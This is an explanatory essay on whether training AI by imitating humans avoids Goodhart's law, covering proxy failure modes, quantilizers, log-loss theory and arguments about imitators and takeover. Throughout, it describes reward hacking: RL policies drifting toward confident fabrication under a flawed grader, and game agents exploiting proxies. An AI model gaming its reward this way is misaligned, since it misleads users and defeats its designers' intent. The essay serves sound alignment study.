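# Does copying human behavior avoid Goodhart's law?

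## Goodhart's law and learning by imitation

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good guide to a goal once people optimize the measure. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a longtime Bank of England economist. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, he said that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The popular version, that a measure is no longer good once it becomes a target, comes from a 1997 paper on university audits by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

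Goodhart's law involves a goal, V, which is what somebody wants, and a proxy, U, which is the measurable thing they optimize in its place. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives the familiar examples of measuring test scores when we care about education and counting steps when we care about health. Developers build most AI systems by optimizing some number, so the law is a lasting concern in AI safety. Some researchers think that training a system only to reproduce what people do avoids the problem.

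An example from Neth shows how a proxy can go wrong even when it measures something good. Suppose a world contains happiness, x, and beauty, y, and its true value is V = x + y. Resources are limited, so 2^x + 2^y cannot exceed 20, and neither quantity can fall below zero. Nobody can measure beauty, so the proxy is U = x. If the world starts at x = y = 3, V is 6. Optimizing U helps at first, because unused resources let x rise to about 3.58 without reducing y. After that, each further gain in x reduces y by more than it adds. The process ends with y at 0 and x at about 4.25, so U has risen while V has fallen from 6 to about 4.25. The size of the potential loss depends on the starting point. If the world starts at x = y = 2, where V is only 4, the same optimization leaves it slightly better off.

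### Four ways for a proxy to fail

In 2017 the AI alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant proposed that Goodhart's law covers at least four different mechanisms. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) then gave formal models of these mechanisms. The paper uses "Goodhart effect" for any case in which optimization makes the statistical relationship between the proxy and the goal collapse.

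The mildest variant is regressional, in which selecting for a high U also selects for whatever separates U from V. Suppose U = V + X, where X is noise, and V and X are independent and follow bell curves with mean zero and the same spread. An option that scores U = 4 then has an expected V of only 2, and the other 2 points are, on average, noise. Similarly, height helps at basketball, but the tallest person in town is probably not the best player.

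Extremal effects appear when optimization reaches options unlike the ones where people observed the link between the proxy and the goal. Sweetness was a decent guide to nourishing food when sweet food meant fruit, but it is a bad guide for someone choosing the sweetest diet a modern supermarket can supply. According to Manheim and Garrabrant, this can happen because the proxy rests on a simplified model that is accurate only in the familiar range, or because the world works differently at the extreme. One of their examples is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limits, which changes the relationship between its readings and storm damage.

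In a causal Goodhart effect, a proxy U is correlated with a goal V, but changing U does not change V. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, imagines policymakers who notice that births follow wedding ring sales by about a year and restrict ring sales to slow population growth. The policy fails because couples marry without rings or have children without marrying. This failure requires an intervention, since a statistician who only selected the years with low ring sales might well find fewer births after them.

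The fourth variant, adversarial, requires a second agent with its own goal. That agent learns that someone is optimizing the proxy U and arranges for high values of U to serve its own goal instead of V. In the standard story, which Manheim and Garrabrant repeat while cautioning that it may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

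Not everyone agrees that regressional effects are examples of Goodhart's law. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, an online reply to Garrabrant, points out that in the basketball case, a seven-foot player is still better on average than one who is six foot three. Height was an imperfect measure before anyone selected on it, and it is no worse among the very tall. The post proposes reserving "Goodhart" for failures beyond the error that any imperfect correlation makes inevitable. Manheim and Garrabrant take nearly the opposite view and call the regressional effect the most fundamental of the four, because it affects every inexact measure.

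The objection seems right for the bell-curve model, where each extra point of U brings half a point of V, however high U goes. It is weaker when the noise has a heavy tail, meaning that enormous errors are more common than enormous successes. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes results showing that, as the tail of the error grows heavier relative to that of the goal, the correlation between U and V among top-scoring options falls toward zero. In the worst regime it turns negative, so harder selection lowers V. Noise can therefore cause a true collapse, but only if its distribution has the right shape. The term "regressional" is also used loosely. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), which applies the four labels to coding agents, defines it as a correlation that degrades under optimization, which is more than Garrabrant meant by it.

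### Copying a person and chasing a score

An imitator learns to copy the recorded actions of a demonstrator, who may be one person or a group. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) treats both as policies, which are rules that give a probability for each action in each situation. According to the paper, we probably want an imitator to make events turn out much as they would have with the demonstrator in charge.

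The simplest way to build an imitator is behavior cloning, which the textbook chapter *Learning from imitation* explains with the example of a car. While a person drives, instruments record the sensor readings and what the driver does with the wheel and gears. Engineers then use these records to train a model to predict the driver's action from the situation, typically by minimizing log loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to what the driver did. The calculation does not include the driver's purposes. According to the chapter, people favor imitation over direct reinforcement partly because it should reduce specification gaming, in which a system meets the letter of its objective in a way its designers did not intend.

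In a second, invented example, a human support clerk answers customers' questions by chat. When a question is hard, the clerk gives a candid answer 90% of the time, which may mean admitting ignorance, a vague answer 9% of the time, and a confident fabrication 1% of the time. The company's automated grader scores each answer on how helpful it appears. Fabrications score highest because they are specific and fluent and always seem to settle the question. Candid answers score second and vague ones last. The goal V is that customers leave with true and useful information, and the proxy U is the grader's score.

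Behavior cloning on the clerk's transcripts makes no use of the grader. If 100 answers in 10,000 are fabrications, the model that predicts the transcripts best is one that gives fabrication a probability of 1%. A model that fabricated more often would fit the record worse. (This supposes that the model can observe whatever the clerk was responding to. *Learning from imitation* warns that a model which copies an expert's manner without the expert's background knowledge may start making things up.)

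Reinforcement learning uses a score, which often comes from a reward model trained to stand in for human judgment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual loop. The policy produces its own answers, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty that discourages the policy from drifting too far from a reference model. If the grader replaces the reward model and the policy starts as a faithful copy of the clerk, the first hundred answers contain about one fabrication, which gets the top score. The update makes fabrications slightly more common, so the next hundred answers contain more of them to reinforce. Unless the penalty prevents this, the policy ends up fabricating nearly every time.

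The transcripts are the same in both cases. In cloning, the clerk's record determines how common each kind of answer should be, whereas in reinforcement learning it is at most a starting point. The worry also applies to real systems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* cites an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which optimizing against an imperfect reward model eventually lowered performance as judged by a stronger reward model.

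### How language models combine the two

Current language models are trained by both imitation and reinforcement learning. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, most of it by people. This is close to behavior cloning, with the writers as demonstrators. The model is then fine-tuned on demonstrations, learning by the same method to predict good answers to requests from a much smaller and more selective set of examples. Reinforcement learning follows.

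Published recipes differ in how much they put into the last step, but the order of the steps is fairly consistent. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and search, describes supervised fine-tuning and then mixed reinforcement learning. The recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) has eight stages. It starts with fine-tuning on about nine million samples, continues with reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding and following instructions, adds three stages for tool use, and ends with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Anthropic gives less detail about the stages in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, but it reports post-training and fine-tuning after pretraining, and mentions paid workers who help improve the company's models by choosing between answers.

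The score can come from a program instead of a learned judge. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on this last phase of training, Verma (2026) distinguishes preference tuning, which uses a learned judge, from reinforcement learning against a program such as a unit test or an exact-match check. A program is harder to game than a learned judge, but it is still a proxy, since code can pass a test without doing what the customer wanted.

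Developers have a reason not to stop at imitation, which is that even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source (*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, 2018). *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) grants that imitation has a safety benefit, since the model aims only at outputs that safe humans would produce, but says there is no reason to expect such a model to generalize beyond the ability of the people it copies. *ZGCM-1* attributes its gains in mathematics and code to the reinforcement stage.

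People also write a smaller share of the demonstrations than they used to. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says that people were once the only source of answers good enough to train on, but that as models improved, cheaper synthetic data became good enough too. A model trained to imitate another model's answers inherits the effects of whatever optimization shaped them.

Strictly speaking, the argument about Goodhart's law is therefore about a pure imitator, which is simpler than a commercial chatbot. Developers train a pure imitator only to predict the demonstrator's actions, and they run it by sampling from its predictions with no further selection. An untuned pretrained model comes close to this when people wrote its training text and users sample from it directly.

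### Optimization pressure

Optimization pressure is how far selecting for a high proxy score moves behavior from a starting distribution. We need this definition before we can ask how much optimization pressure imitation involves. Manheim and Garrabrant model selection as a threshold, in which the optimizer allows only states whose proxy value is at least some level c. *Take Goodhart Seriously* uses a similar model that keeps only the top fraction of options by proxy score and then shrinks that fraction. Both models start with a spread of options and shift probability toward those with high scores.

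One common measure of the distance is the largest factor by which any action becomes more likely. Another is KL divergence, which summarizes the difference between two probability distributions in a single number, in units called nats. Here are both measures for the clerk, with the clerk's own habits as the starting distribution.

| Answers kept | Candid | Vague | Fabricated | Largest factor | KL divergence (nats) |
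|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 90% | 9% | 1% | 1 | 0 |
| Top 10% by grader's score | 90% | 0% | 10% | 10 | 0.23 |
| Top 1% by grader's score | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100 | 4.6 |

In the middle row, the policy is as candid as the clerk and its KL divergence from the clerk is small, yet it fabricates ten times as often. KL divergence averages over all behavior, so it can stay small despite a large change in a rare action, which is a reason to track the fabrication rate as well.

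Pressure is not bad in itself. With a better grader, the same selection would have removed both vague answers and fabrications. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats pressure as a matter of degree and proves a result it calls Goldilocks' law. Even when designers can convey only a little information about what they want, some proxy exists that improves on present performance, provided that the agent's capabilities are constrained enough. In the same model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes such a proxy causes catastrophe. A perfect pure imitator applies no pressure, so it also gives up any improvement that moderate pressure would have brought.

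A perfect clone is at zero distance from the demonstrator, but optimization has moved it very far from the random network that existed before training. Much of the disagreement about imitation is over which of these two distances matters.

### The claim and the objections to it

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) argues informally that because an imitation learner aims to imitate its mentor, we should expect it mostly to act only as the mentor would. Applied to Goodhart's law, the argument is that a pure imitator avoids Goodhart effects because its training moves it toward the frequencies of human behavior and does not push any proxy beyond the level humans already reach.

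One objection to the claim that imitation avoids Goodhart's law is that imitation training maximizes likelihood, which is itself a proxy and can increase without behavior getting better. Another is that human behavior is a flawed guide to human values, so even a perfect copy may not reflect those values. The last is that the systems people use add selection on top of imitation, which brings back the optimization pressure that imitation was supposed to avoid.

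## The case that copying people puts no pressure on a proxy

The argument that a pure imitator avoids Goodhart effects has four steps.

1. A Goodhart effect needs selection for a proxy. Something has to favor options because they score well on U.
2. A pure imitator has a different target, which is a fixed distribution of human actions: how often the demonstrator does each thing in each situation.
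3. An imitator that matches this distribution and samples from it makes no action more likely than it was for the demonstrator.
4. The actions that U overrates therefore stay as rare as they are among humans.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, supports the claim that Goodhart effects need selection. It describes four kinds of Goodhart effect that tend to appear in order as optimization power rises: regressional, causal, extremal, then adversarial. A system that applies no optimization power to U should therefore show none of these effects.

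Suppose the support clerk's company switches to a grader that scores fabrications even higher, or to one that checks facts and gives fabrications zero. Reinforcement learning would produce very different policies under those two graders, but the clone would fabricate 1% of the time under both.

This conclusion is about rates. A clone that answers a million hard questions will produce about 10,000 fabrications, far more than one clerk could. These fabrications are not a Goodhart effect, because nobody selected for them, but customers still receive them.

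### When an adversary places the errors

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formalized the argument in 2016. Taylor starts with a base distribution of actions, such as the actions people take, and assumes that the average gap between U and V over this distribution is at most a number k. The designer does not know which actions carry the error. To be safe, Taylor imagines an adversary who sees the chosen policy and puts the errors where they hurt it most, while keeping the average over the base distribution within k.

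Suppose the clerk's answers are the base distribution and k is 0.05 points per answer. Fabrications make up 1% of the answers, so the adversary can use the whole allowance on them and make the grader overrate each one by 5 points. A policy that always fabricates then loses 5 points per answer, while the clone loses 0.05.

In general, the worst-case loss is k multiplied by the largest factor by which the policy makes any action more likely. An exact imitator has a factor of 1. Every other policy has a larger factor, because probabilities add up to 1 and making some actions rarer makes others more common. Exact imitation therefore has the smallest worst-case loss from errors in the proxy. It may still be the wrong choice, because a policy with a larger worst-case loss may earn a higher U.

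### Why only exact imitation has a guarantee

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, extends this to a "robust reward problem", where the goal is V = U + I. The explicit reward, U, is what the designer wrote down. The implicit reward, I, is everything the designer left out, and it can be positive or negative. The agent knows U and has a set of human demonstrations, but does not know I.

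No strategy is safe if I is unrestricted, so Carey requires the demonstrations to be k-adequate, meaning that the mean of I under them is at least -k. The idea is that a teacher may leave a requirement out of the instructions, but must then follow it when demonstrating the task.

The guarantee for imitation has a one-line proof. An exact imitator takes each action as often as the demonstrator does, so it has the same mean U and mean I. Its mean I is at least -k, so its mean V is at least its mean U minus k.

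Carey also proves that any other strategy can do arbitrarily badly when there is no limit on I. A policy that differs from the demonstrations must take some action more often than the demonstrator and another less often. An adversary can attach a huge hidden penalty to the first action and a huge hidden bonus to the second, sized to cancel out at the demonstrator's frequencies. The demonstrations still look fine, but under the new policy the penalty outweighs the bonus.

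For example, a policy might fabricate 2% of the time instead of the clerk's 1%, and be candid 89% of the time instead of 90%. If each fabrication carries a hidden penalty of 100,000 and each candid answer a hidden bonus of about 1,111, the clerk's penalties and bonuses average -1,000 and +1,000 per answer, which cancel. The new policy's average -2,000 and about +989, for a net loss of about 1,011 per answer. The adversary can multiply the penalty and bonus by any factor, so the loss has no limit.

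The same proof applies to a policy that fabricates less often than the clerk, because the adversary can make fabrications secretly very good and candid answers secretly very bad. That is absurd for a support desk, where everybody knows that fabrications are bad. The theorem is strong because it assumes the designer knows nothing about I, so it is most persuasive for tasks where that is true. The guarantee also depends on the quality of the demonstrations. If people do a task badly in ways that U misses, k is large and the guarantee is weak.

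### Copies that are nearly exact

Training never produces an exact clone, and Carey's theorem doesn't cover approximate ones. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a weaker result that does, assuming that the proxy's error, U − V, always lies in an interval of width M. If a policy is at KL divergence d from a base policy, its mean error differs from the base policy's by at most M × √(d/2).

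The proof combines two bounds. Changing the policy can shift the mean of such a quantity by at most M times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two policies give to any set of outcomes. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, that distance is at most √(d/2). An exact copy has d = 0 and so adds no error, while a copy with d = 0.02 nats adds at most a tenth of M.

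The bound can be loose. Selecting the top 10% of the clerk's answers gives a KL divergence of 0.23 nats, so the formula allows a shift of up to 0.34M. The shift can actually be at most 0.09M, because the selection moves only 9% of the probability from vague answers to fabrications.

Small inaccuracies can also build up over a long series of actions. If a clone is 1% more likely than the demonstrator to take a certain kind of action at each of 500 steps, it is about 145 times as likely to take that kind of action at all 500. An early mistake can also lead the clone into situations the demonstrator would never have reached.

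Cohen and colleagues address this with an imitator that learns while it acts, in a world that never resets. The imitator underestimates the probability of each available action and, with the leftover probability, asks the demonstrator what to do. They prove that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout, its probability under the imitator also has an upper bound. Requests for help quickly become rarer. This extends the argument from a perfect copy to an imitator that learns from scratch, but the demonstrator must remain available. Ordinary behavior cloning has no such mechanism for requesting help.

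### Quantilizers

Taylor's set-up also leads to a compromise between imitating and optimizing, called a quantilizer. It ranks the demonstrated actions by U, keeps the top fraction q, and samples from those in proportion to how common they were. With q = 1, it is a pure imitator. As q shrinks toward zero, it gets closer to always picking the highest-scoring action anyone demonstrated.

The remaining actions had a total probability of q, so the quantilizer divides each one's probability by q to make them add up to 1. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announces Taylor's work, explains that a quantilizer using the top 10% has an expected cost at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and one using the top 1% at most 100 times. Among policies that respect a given limit, the quantilizer also scores highest on U, because it puts as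 much probability as the limit allows on the best-scoring actions.

Suppose that I is never positive, so an action can be worse than its U score but not better. An imitator's guarantee is its mean U minus k, and a quantilizer's is its mean U minus k/q. The quantilizer therefore has the better guarantee when its mean U exceeds the imitator's by more than k(1 − q)/q, which is 9k when q = 0.1.

In the clerk's case, either the quantilizer or the clone can do better. Suppose the grader gives 10 points to a fabrication, 8 to a candid answer and 2 to a vague one, and is wrong only about fabrications. The clerk's answers average 7.48 points and the top 10% average 8.2, a gain of 0.72. If a fabrication is really worth 5 points, k is 0.05 and the gain only has to exceed 0.45 for the quantilizer to do better. Its true value is 7.7, against 7.43 for the clone. If a fabrication is really worth -20 points,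 k is 0.3 and the gain would have to exceed 2.7. The quantilizer's true value is then 5.2, against 7.18 for the clone. To choose between them, a designer needs an estimate of how bad the hidden errors are, and a designer with a flawed proxy may not have one.

Carey shows that the best strategy also depends on which limits I has.

| What the designer can assume about I | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed mean V |
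|---|---|---|
| Never above 0 | Quantilizer, with q chosen to suit the task | Its mean U − k/q |
| Never below −c | Imitation or maximizing U, whichever guarantee is higher | Mean U of the demonstrations − k, or highest U − c |
| No limit in either direction | Imitation | Mean U of the demonstrations − k |

The assumption that I is never positive may suit a narrow task with a thorough proxy. It is harder to defend for open-ended work, where an ordinary action can have large benefits and harms that the proxy doesn't measure. Human behavior may then be acceptable on average only because the unmeasured benefits offset the unmeasured harms, and a quantilizer could keep the harms while losing the benefits. MIRI lists this among the cases that Taylor found quantilizers handle poorly.

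Repeated choices are another such case. If a quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes two independent choices, a harmful pair of actions can become 100 times as likely as it would be if the people it copies were choosing. With six choices, a harmful sequence can become a million times as likely. An exact imitator produces every sequence exactly as often as those people would, however many choices it makes.

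### Three experiments

Carey tested these ideas in three simulated games, each with a proxy that differed from the true objective. The imitators and quantilizers learned by behavior cloning from human play. A reinforcement learning agent learned only from the proxy.

| Game | Human trajectories | Proxy | True objective | What reinforcement learning did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right | Reach the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill and did not go to the finish |
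| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Stay up and move forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score, minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | Trapped the ball there indefinitely |

In all three games, reinforcement learning earned a high proxy score but did badly on the true objective, and the quantilizers beat it. They did less well against pure imitation. In Hopper, a quantilizer that used the top 1% of trajectories did substantially better than the imitator, but those with a larger q hardly improved on it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. According to the paper's abstract, quantilization outperforms baselines on these tasks, which is true of reinforcement learning but not of imitation.

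The results also fit the theory poorly. Only Video Pinball met the condition for the quantilizer's guarantee, because its hidden reward could only be a penalty, yet quantilizers did best in Hopper. Carey points out that the guarantee applies to a perfect quantilizer with access to the full distribution of human play, while the trained ones learned an approximation of that distribution from a sample. A simpler explanation for the success in Hopper is that people who leaned forward more also tended to play better, so selecting for lean also selected for skill.

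In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, copying human play beat optimizing a bad proxy, and adding mild selection on top of copying (quantilizing) made results slightly worse. The tests were small, with five training runs for each quantilizer. The Hopper imitator was also not quite pure, because it used the average of its predicted movements at each joint instead of sampling one.

### Catastrophe as a failure of imitation

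Other writers argue for imitation without referring to a proxy or an error budget. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and then does it. Its main safety advantage is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do", so it will not plot to take over the world unless its user would. Christiano values how simple and robust this reasoning is, but he rejects the proposal because a machine that cannot match a person exactly may be a poor guide to what the person wanted.

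*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) applies similar reasoning to human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they had it. An AI that took control and let humanity die out would be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and easy to tell apart from one. An advanced imitator should imitate well, so it should not do this.

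Cohen and Hutter accept that training an imitator involves powerful optimization, but they argue that the optimization aims at being indistinguishable from humans, and that this target is safe. They conclude that anyone who predicts catastrophe from an imitator must justify every step carefully, and they rebut six attempts to do so.

The argument is strongest as a reason to expect that an imitator won't act in ways that would be wildly out of character for a person. It doesn't cover cases where the imitator has abilities that its demonstrators lacked. History contains no examples of people suddenly becoming able to dominate everyone else, so a model with that ability would have to extrapolate, and some people might well seize the chance. The argument also doesn't rule out ordinary human faults, which a good imitation will include.

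### Imitation and the pursuit of outcomes

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* calls an objective "consequentialist" if it scores outcomes and "deontological" if it scores actions directly, for example by whether they match what a human did. Its proofs of catastrophe are about consequentialist objectives, which let a capable agent search a vast space of strategies for whatever produces the highest-scoring outcome, including strategies that no designer thought of. This freedom is also what makes such an agent useful, since a designer could reward it for curing cancer without knowing how to do it.

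Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a similar distinction. He argues that a system that does something impressive either searched for actions that would bring about a desired result or learned the actions from people who already knew them. A system that searches will by default use any available means, so one with the goal of making someone happy might drug them. Imitating people gives a system their restraint along with their skills. But Byrnes does not expect imitation to produce superintelligence, so he thinks developers will turn to the more dangerous method, search.

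*LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that today's language models still get most of their abilities from imitation. One reason is that a model learns something from every piece of text it imitates, but in reinforcement learning it may get little more than a pass or fail from a long attempt. Byrnes estimates that even if reinforcement learning used half the computing power in training, it might supply only 0.01% of the information.

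Byrnes also cites an experiment in which models without this reinforcement learning could generally solve the same problems as models with it, if given up to about a thousand tries. Raising a success rate from 0.1% to 90% takes about ten bits of selection, while getting from random text to 0.1% could take hundreds. Byrnes warns that this evidence comes from older, open models. Another paper reports that models trained with reinforcement learning solved problems that the original models never solved.

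Even if Byrnes is right about abilities, his conclusion may not apply to behavior. A commenter on the post objected that a model's goals and dispositions might take very little information to specify yet matter far more than the facts it knows, and Byrnes broadly agreed. In the clerk example, turning a faithful clone into one that always fabricates raises the probability of fabrication from 1% to 100%, which takes fewer than seven bits.

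AI training is also shifting away from ever-larger pretraining and toward large amounts of reinforcement learning, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. Byrnes expects this shift to dilute the decency that models pick up from human text.

Byrnes's example of imitation on its own is Sydney, Microsoft's 2023 Bing chatbot, which by his account had no reinforcement learning. Sydney was badly misaligned, but it misbehaved in humanlike ways and did not relentlessly pursue a score. Byrnes thinks newer models do show some of that pursuit, and he considers it a bad sign that comparatively little reinforcement learning was enough to cause it.

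## Why log loss is lowest when the model matches the demonstrator

The argument that imitation puts no pressure on a proxy assumes that training moves a model toward the demonstrator's frequencies and then stops. Whether this happens depends on the score that training uses. Weather forecasters faced a similar problem. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), Brier was the first to look, in 1950, for a way to score forecasts that a dishonest forecaster could not game.

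A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Log loss, which behavior cloning minimizes, is strictly proper. For a single action it equals −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the demonstrator's action. The loss is 0 if that probability was 100%, 0.69 if it was 50%, and 4.6 if it was 1%.

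### Entropy plus divergence

Suppose the demonstrator takes action a with probability p(a), and the model gives it probability q(a). The expected log loss is

L(q) = −Σ p(a) ln q(a).

Adding and subtracting Σ p(a) ln p(a) splits this into two parts:

L(q) = −Σ p(a) ln p(a) + Σ p(a) ln [p(a)/q(a)] = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q).

H(p) is the demonstrator's entropy, which measures how unpredictable the demonstrator is. It doesn't depend on the model, so training can lower the loss only by reducing the KL divergence. Because ln x is never more than x − 1, −KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) ln [q(a)/p(a)] is at most Σ [q(a) − p(a)], which cannot exceed zero. KL divergence is therefore never negative, and it equals zero only when q and p are the same, so log loss is lowest only when the model matches the demonstrator.

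Suppose a person chooses A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. The entropy of this choice is 0.611 nats, which is the lowest expected log loss any forecast can have.

| Probability given to A | Expected log loss | Excess over the minimum | Expected linear score | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.082 | 0.500 | 50% |
| 70% | 0.611 | 0 | 0.580 | 70% |
| 99% | 1.389 | 0.778 | 0.696 | 70% |

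The linear score is the probability the model gave to what happened, and higher is better. Here its average is 0.3 + 0.4q, so it is highest when the model gives A 100%. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) classifies the linear score as improper because it encourages forecasters to exaggerate the probability of the most likely outcomes.

Accuracy measures only whether the action the model rated most likely was the one the person took. Gneiting and Raftery class it as proper but not strictly proper, since a model that gives that action a 70% chance scores the same as one that gives it 99%. If engineers instead sample an action from the model and count how often it matches the person's, the expected match rate is again 0.3 + 0.4q. This is highest when q = 1, so training on that count would produce a model that always chooses A, even if the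 person only usually does.

Brier's score, the squared gap between the forecast and what happened (counted as 1 or 0), is also strictly proper, so it has its minimum in the same place as log loss. But as Waghmare and Ziegel point out, proper scores can rank imperfect models differently, even with unlimited data. Suppose the support clerk fabricates 1% of answers, one clone fabricates 5%, and another fabricates 0.01%. Brier's score ranks the 0.01% clone higher because it is off by fewer percentage points. Log loss ranks the 5% clone higher, with an excess loss of 0.025 nats against 0.036, because it heavily penalizes models that give very little probability to things the demonstrator really does.

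### Why there is no gain past the target

A neural network usually computes a raw score for each action and converts these scores into probabilities. The slope of the expected log loss with respect to an action's score is q(a) − p(a), the model's probability minus the demonstrator's. Training therefore raises the scores of actions to which the model assigns too little probability and lowers the scores of those to which it assigns too much. The slope is zero when the two probabilities are equal.

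Reinforcement learning maximizes expected reward, and the corresponding slope is q(a) multiplied by the gap between the action's reward and the policy's average reward. For the highest-scoring action, that gap is positive as long as the policy sometimes takes a lower-scoring action. Under the support company's grader, a policy that fabricates 99% of the time can still increase its expected reward by fabricating more, so expected reward does not peak at 1%.

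Log loss penalizes every exaggeration, but the penalty for exaggerating a rare behavior can be small. If a clone fabricates 2% of the time instead of 1%, and gives correspondingly fewer candid answers, its loss rises by only 0.003 nats, which is less than 1% of the 0.358-nat entropy of the clerk's answers.

Training needs enough data to detect a difference that small. Over 10,000 answers, the accurate clone's advantage adds up to about 31 nats, give or take 7, so that clone will almost certainly fit the record better. Over 100 answers, the expected advantage is 0.3 nats. There is a 26% chance that the clerk fabricates at least twice in those 100, in which case the clone that fabricates too often fits better.

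### From single actions to whole texts

A language model predicts one token, or piece of text, at a time. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole text is the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on. Logarithms turn this product into a sum, so the log losses of the tokens add up to the log loss of the whole text. Cao and Vempala (2025) state in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* that the number of tokens times the average loss per token equals the entropy of the text distribution plus the KL divergence from the model to that distribution, averaged over real texts.

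A model therefore cannot reach the minimum by getting only the frequencies of individual words right. Suppose the person who chooses A 70% of the time now chooses twice, and always repeats the first choice. A model that predicts 70% A at both steps has the right overall frequencies, but its expected loss is 1.222 nats, against a minimum of 0.611. When it generates pairs, 42% of them are mixed, which the person never produces. If the model also learns to repeat the first choice, its expected loss falls to the minimum.

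Cao and Vempala also prove that if a test can tell a model's text from real text, a somewhat larger model could achieve a lower log loss. If the test examines k tokens at a time and flags the model's text more often than real text by a margin α, the average loss per token could be reduced by at least α²/(4k). For a 10-token test with a margin of 10 percentage points, the reduction is 0.00025 nats. So if such a test could detect that a clone fabricates more often than the clerk, the clone's loss could still be reduced.

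Their main theorem is that, for recurrent neural networks, minimizing the loss is enough to defeat all tests up to a given size, even if nobody knows what the tests are. But the theorem assumes that training finds the minimum, and the running time of the network it describes may grow exponentially with k. Some predictions are also too hard to compute. To continue the phrase "The prime factors of 49990139543 are", a model has to factor the number, whereas a person writing the text could have picked the primes first and multiplied them.

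AI companies track this loss closely, often as perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token in nats. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed perplexity as a common measure for comparing developers' models. Anthropic's Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing his company's loss curve, and noted that pretraining loss does not depend on the later reinforcement learning. The curves therefore describe models while they are still close to pure imitators.

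A falling loss curve shows that a model is getting closer to human text, but not how far away it still is. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that this distance, the KL divergence, cannot in general be estimated, because it depends on the unknown true probabilities of the text. The measured loss gives only an upper limit on it.

### The two orders of KL divergence

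KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. KL(demonstrator ‖ model) averages over the demonstrator's actions, while KL(model ‖ demonstrator) averages over the model's. Training on log loss reduces KL(demonstrator ‖ model) because the training data consists of the demonstrator's actions.

If a clone behaves like the clerk 99% of the time and insults the customer the other 1%, KL(clerk ‖ clone) is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, but KL(clone ‖ clerk) is infinite because the clerk never insults customers. If a policy keeps only the top 10% of the clerk's answers by the grader's score, KL(policy ‖ clerk) is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, but KL(clerk ‖ policy) is infinite because the policy never gives the vague answers that the clerk sometimes gives.

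This matters for the worst-case guarantees, which depend on the largest factor by which any action becomes more likely. Low log loss doesn't limit that factor, which is infinite for the insulting clone, but it does limit how often the clone does things the clerk never does. If KL(clerk ‖ clone) is d, the total probability of all such actions is at most 1 − e^(−d), which is about 1% when d is 0.01. The bound on the shift in a proxy's error, M × √(d/2), also holds for either order of the KL divergence, because it comes from total variation distance, which is the same in both directions. So if the harm of each action has a limit, a nearly exact clone can do only limited harm on average. If one rare action could be catastrophic, a small excess loss is less reassuring.

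To reduce KL(model ‖ demonstrator) directly, developers need to know how likely the demonstrator is to produce the model's own outputs. A transcript of human behavior doesn't include those probabilities. When the demonstrator is another language model, developers can often get them from that model.

### What the result assumes

The identity is exact, but a trained model will end up near the demonstrator only under certain conditions.

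1. The record must be large enough that the average loss on it is close to the expected loss.
2. Some setting of the model's parameters must reproduce the demonstrator's policy. Researchers call this realizability.
3. Training must find that setting, or one almost as good.
4. The model must face the kinds of situations that the demonstrator faced.

If the model cannot represent the demonstrator or training fails, the lowest-loss policy it finds may behave quite differently from the demonstrator. The match is also guaranteed only in situations that occur in the data, because the loss is measured only on those. Waghmare and Ziegel give a theorem that minimizing a strictly proper score fixes input-dependent forecasts only for inputs that occur in the data. Two clones could agree on every question customers ever asked the clerk and do opposite things on a new kind of question, yet have the same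 expected loss. Low loss therefore doesn't guarantee that a clone will match the clerk if it drifts into unfamiliar situations.

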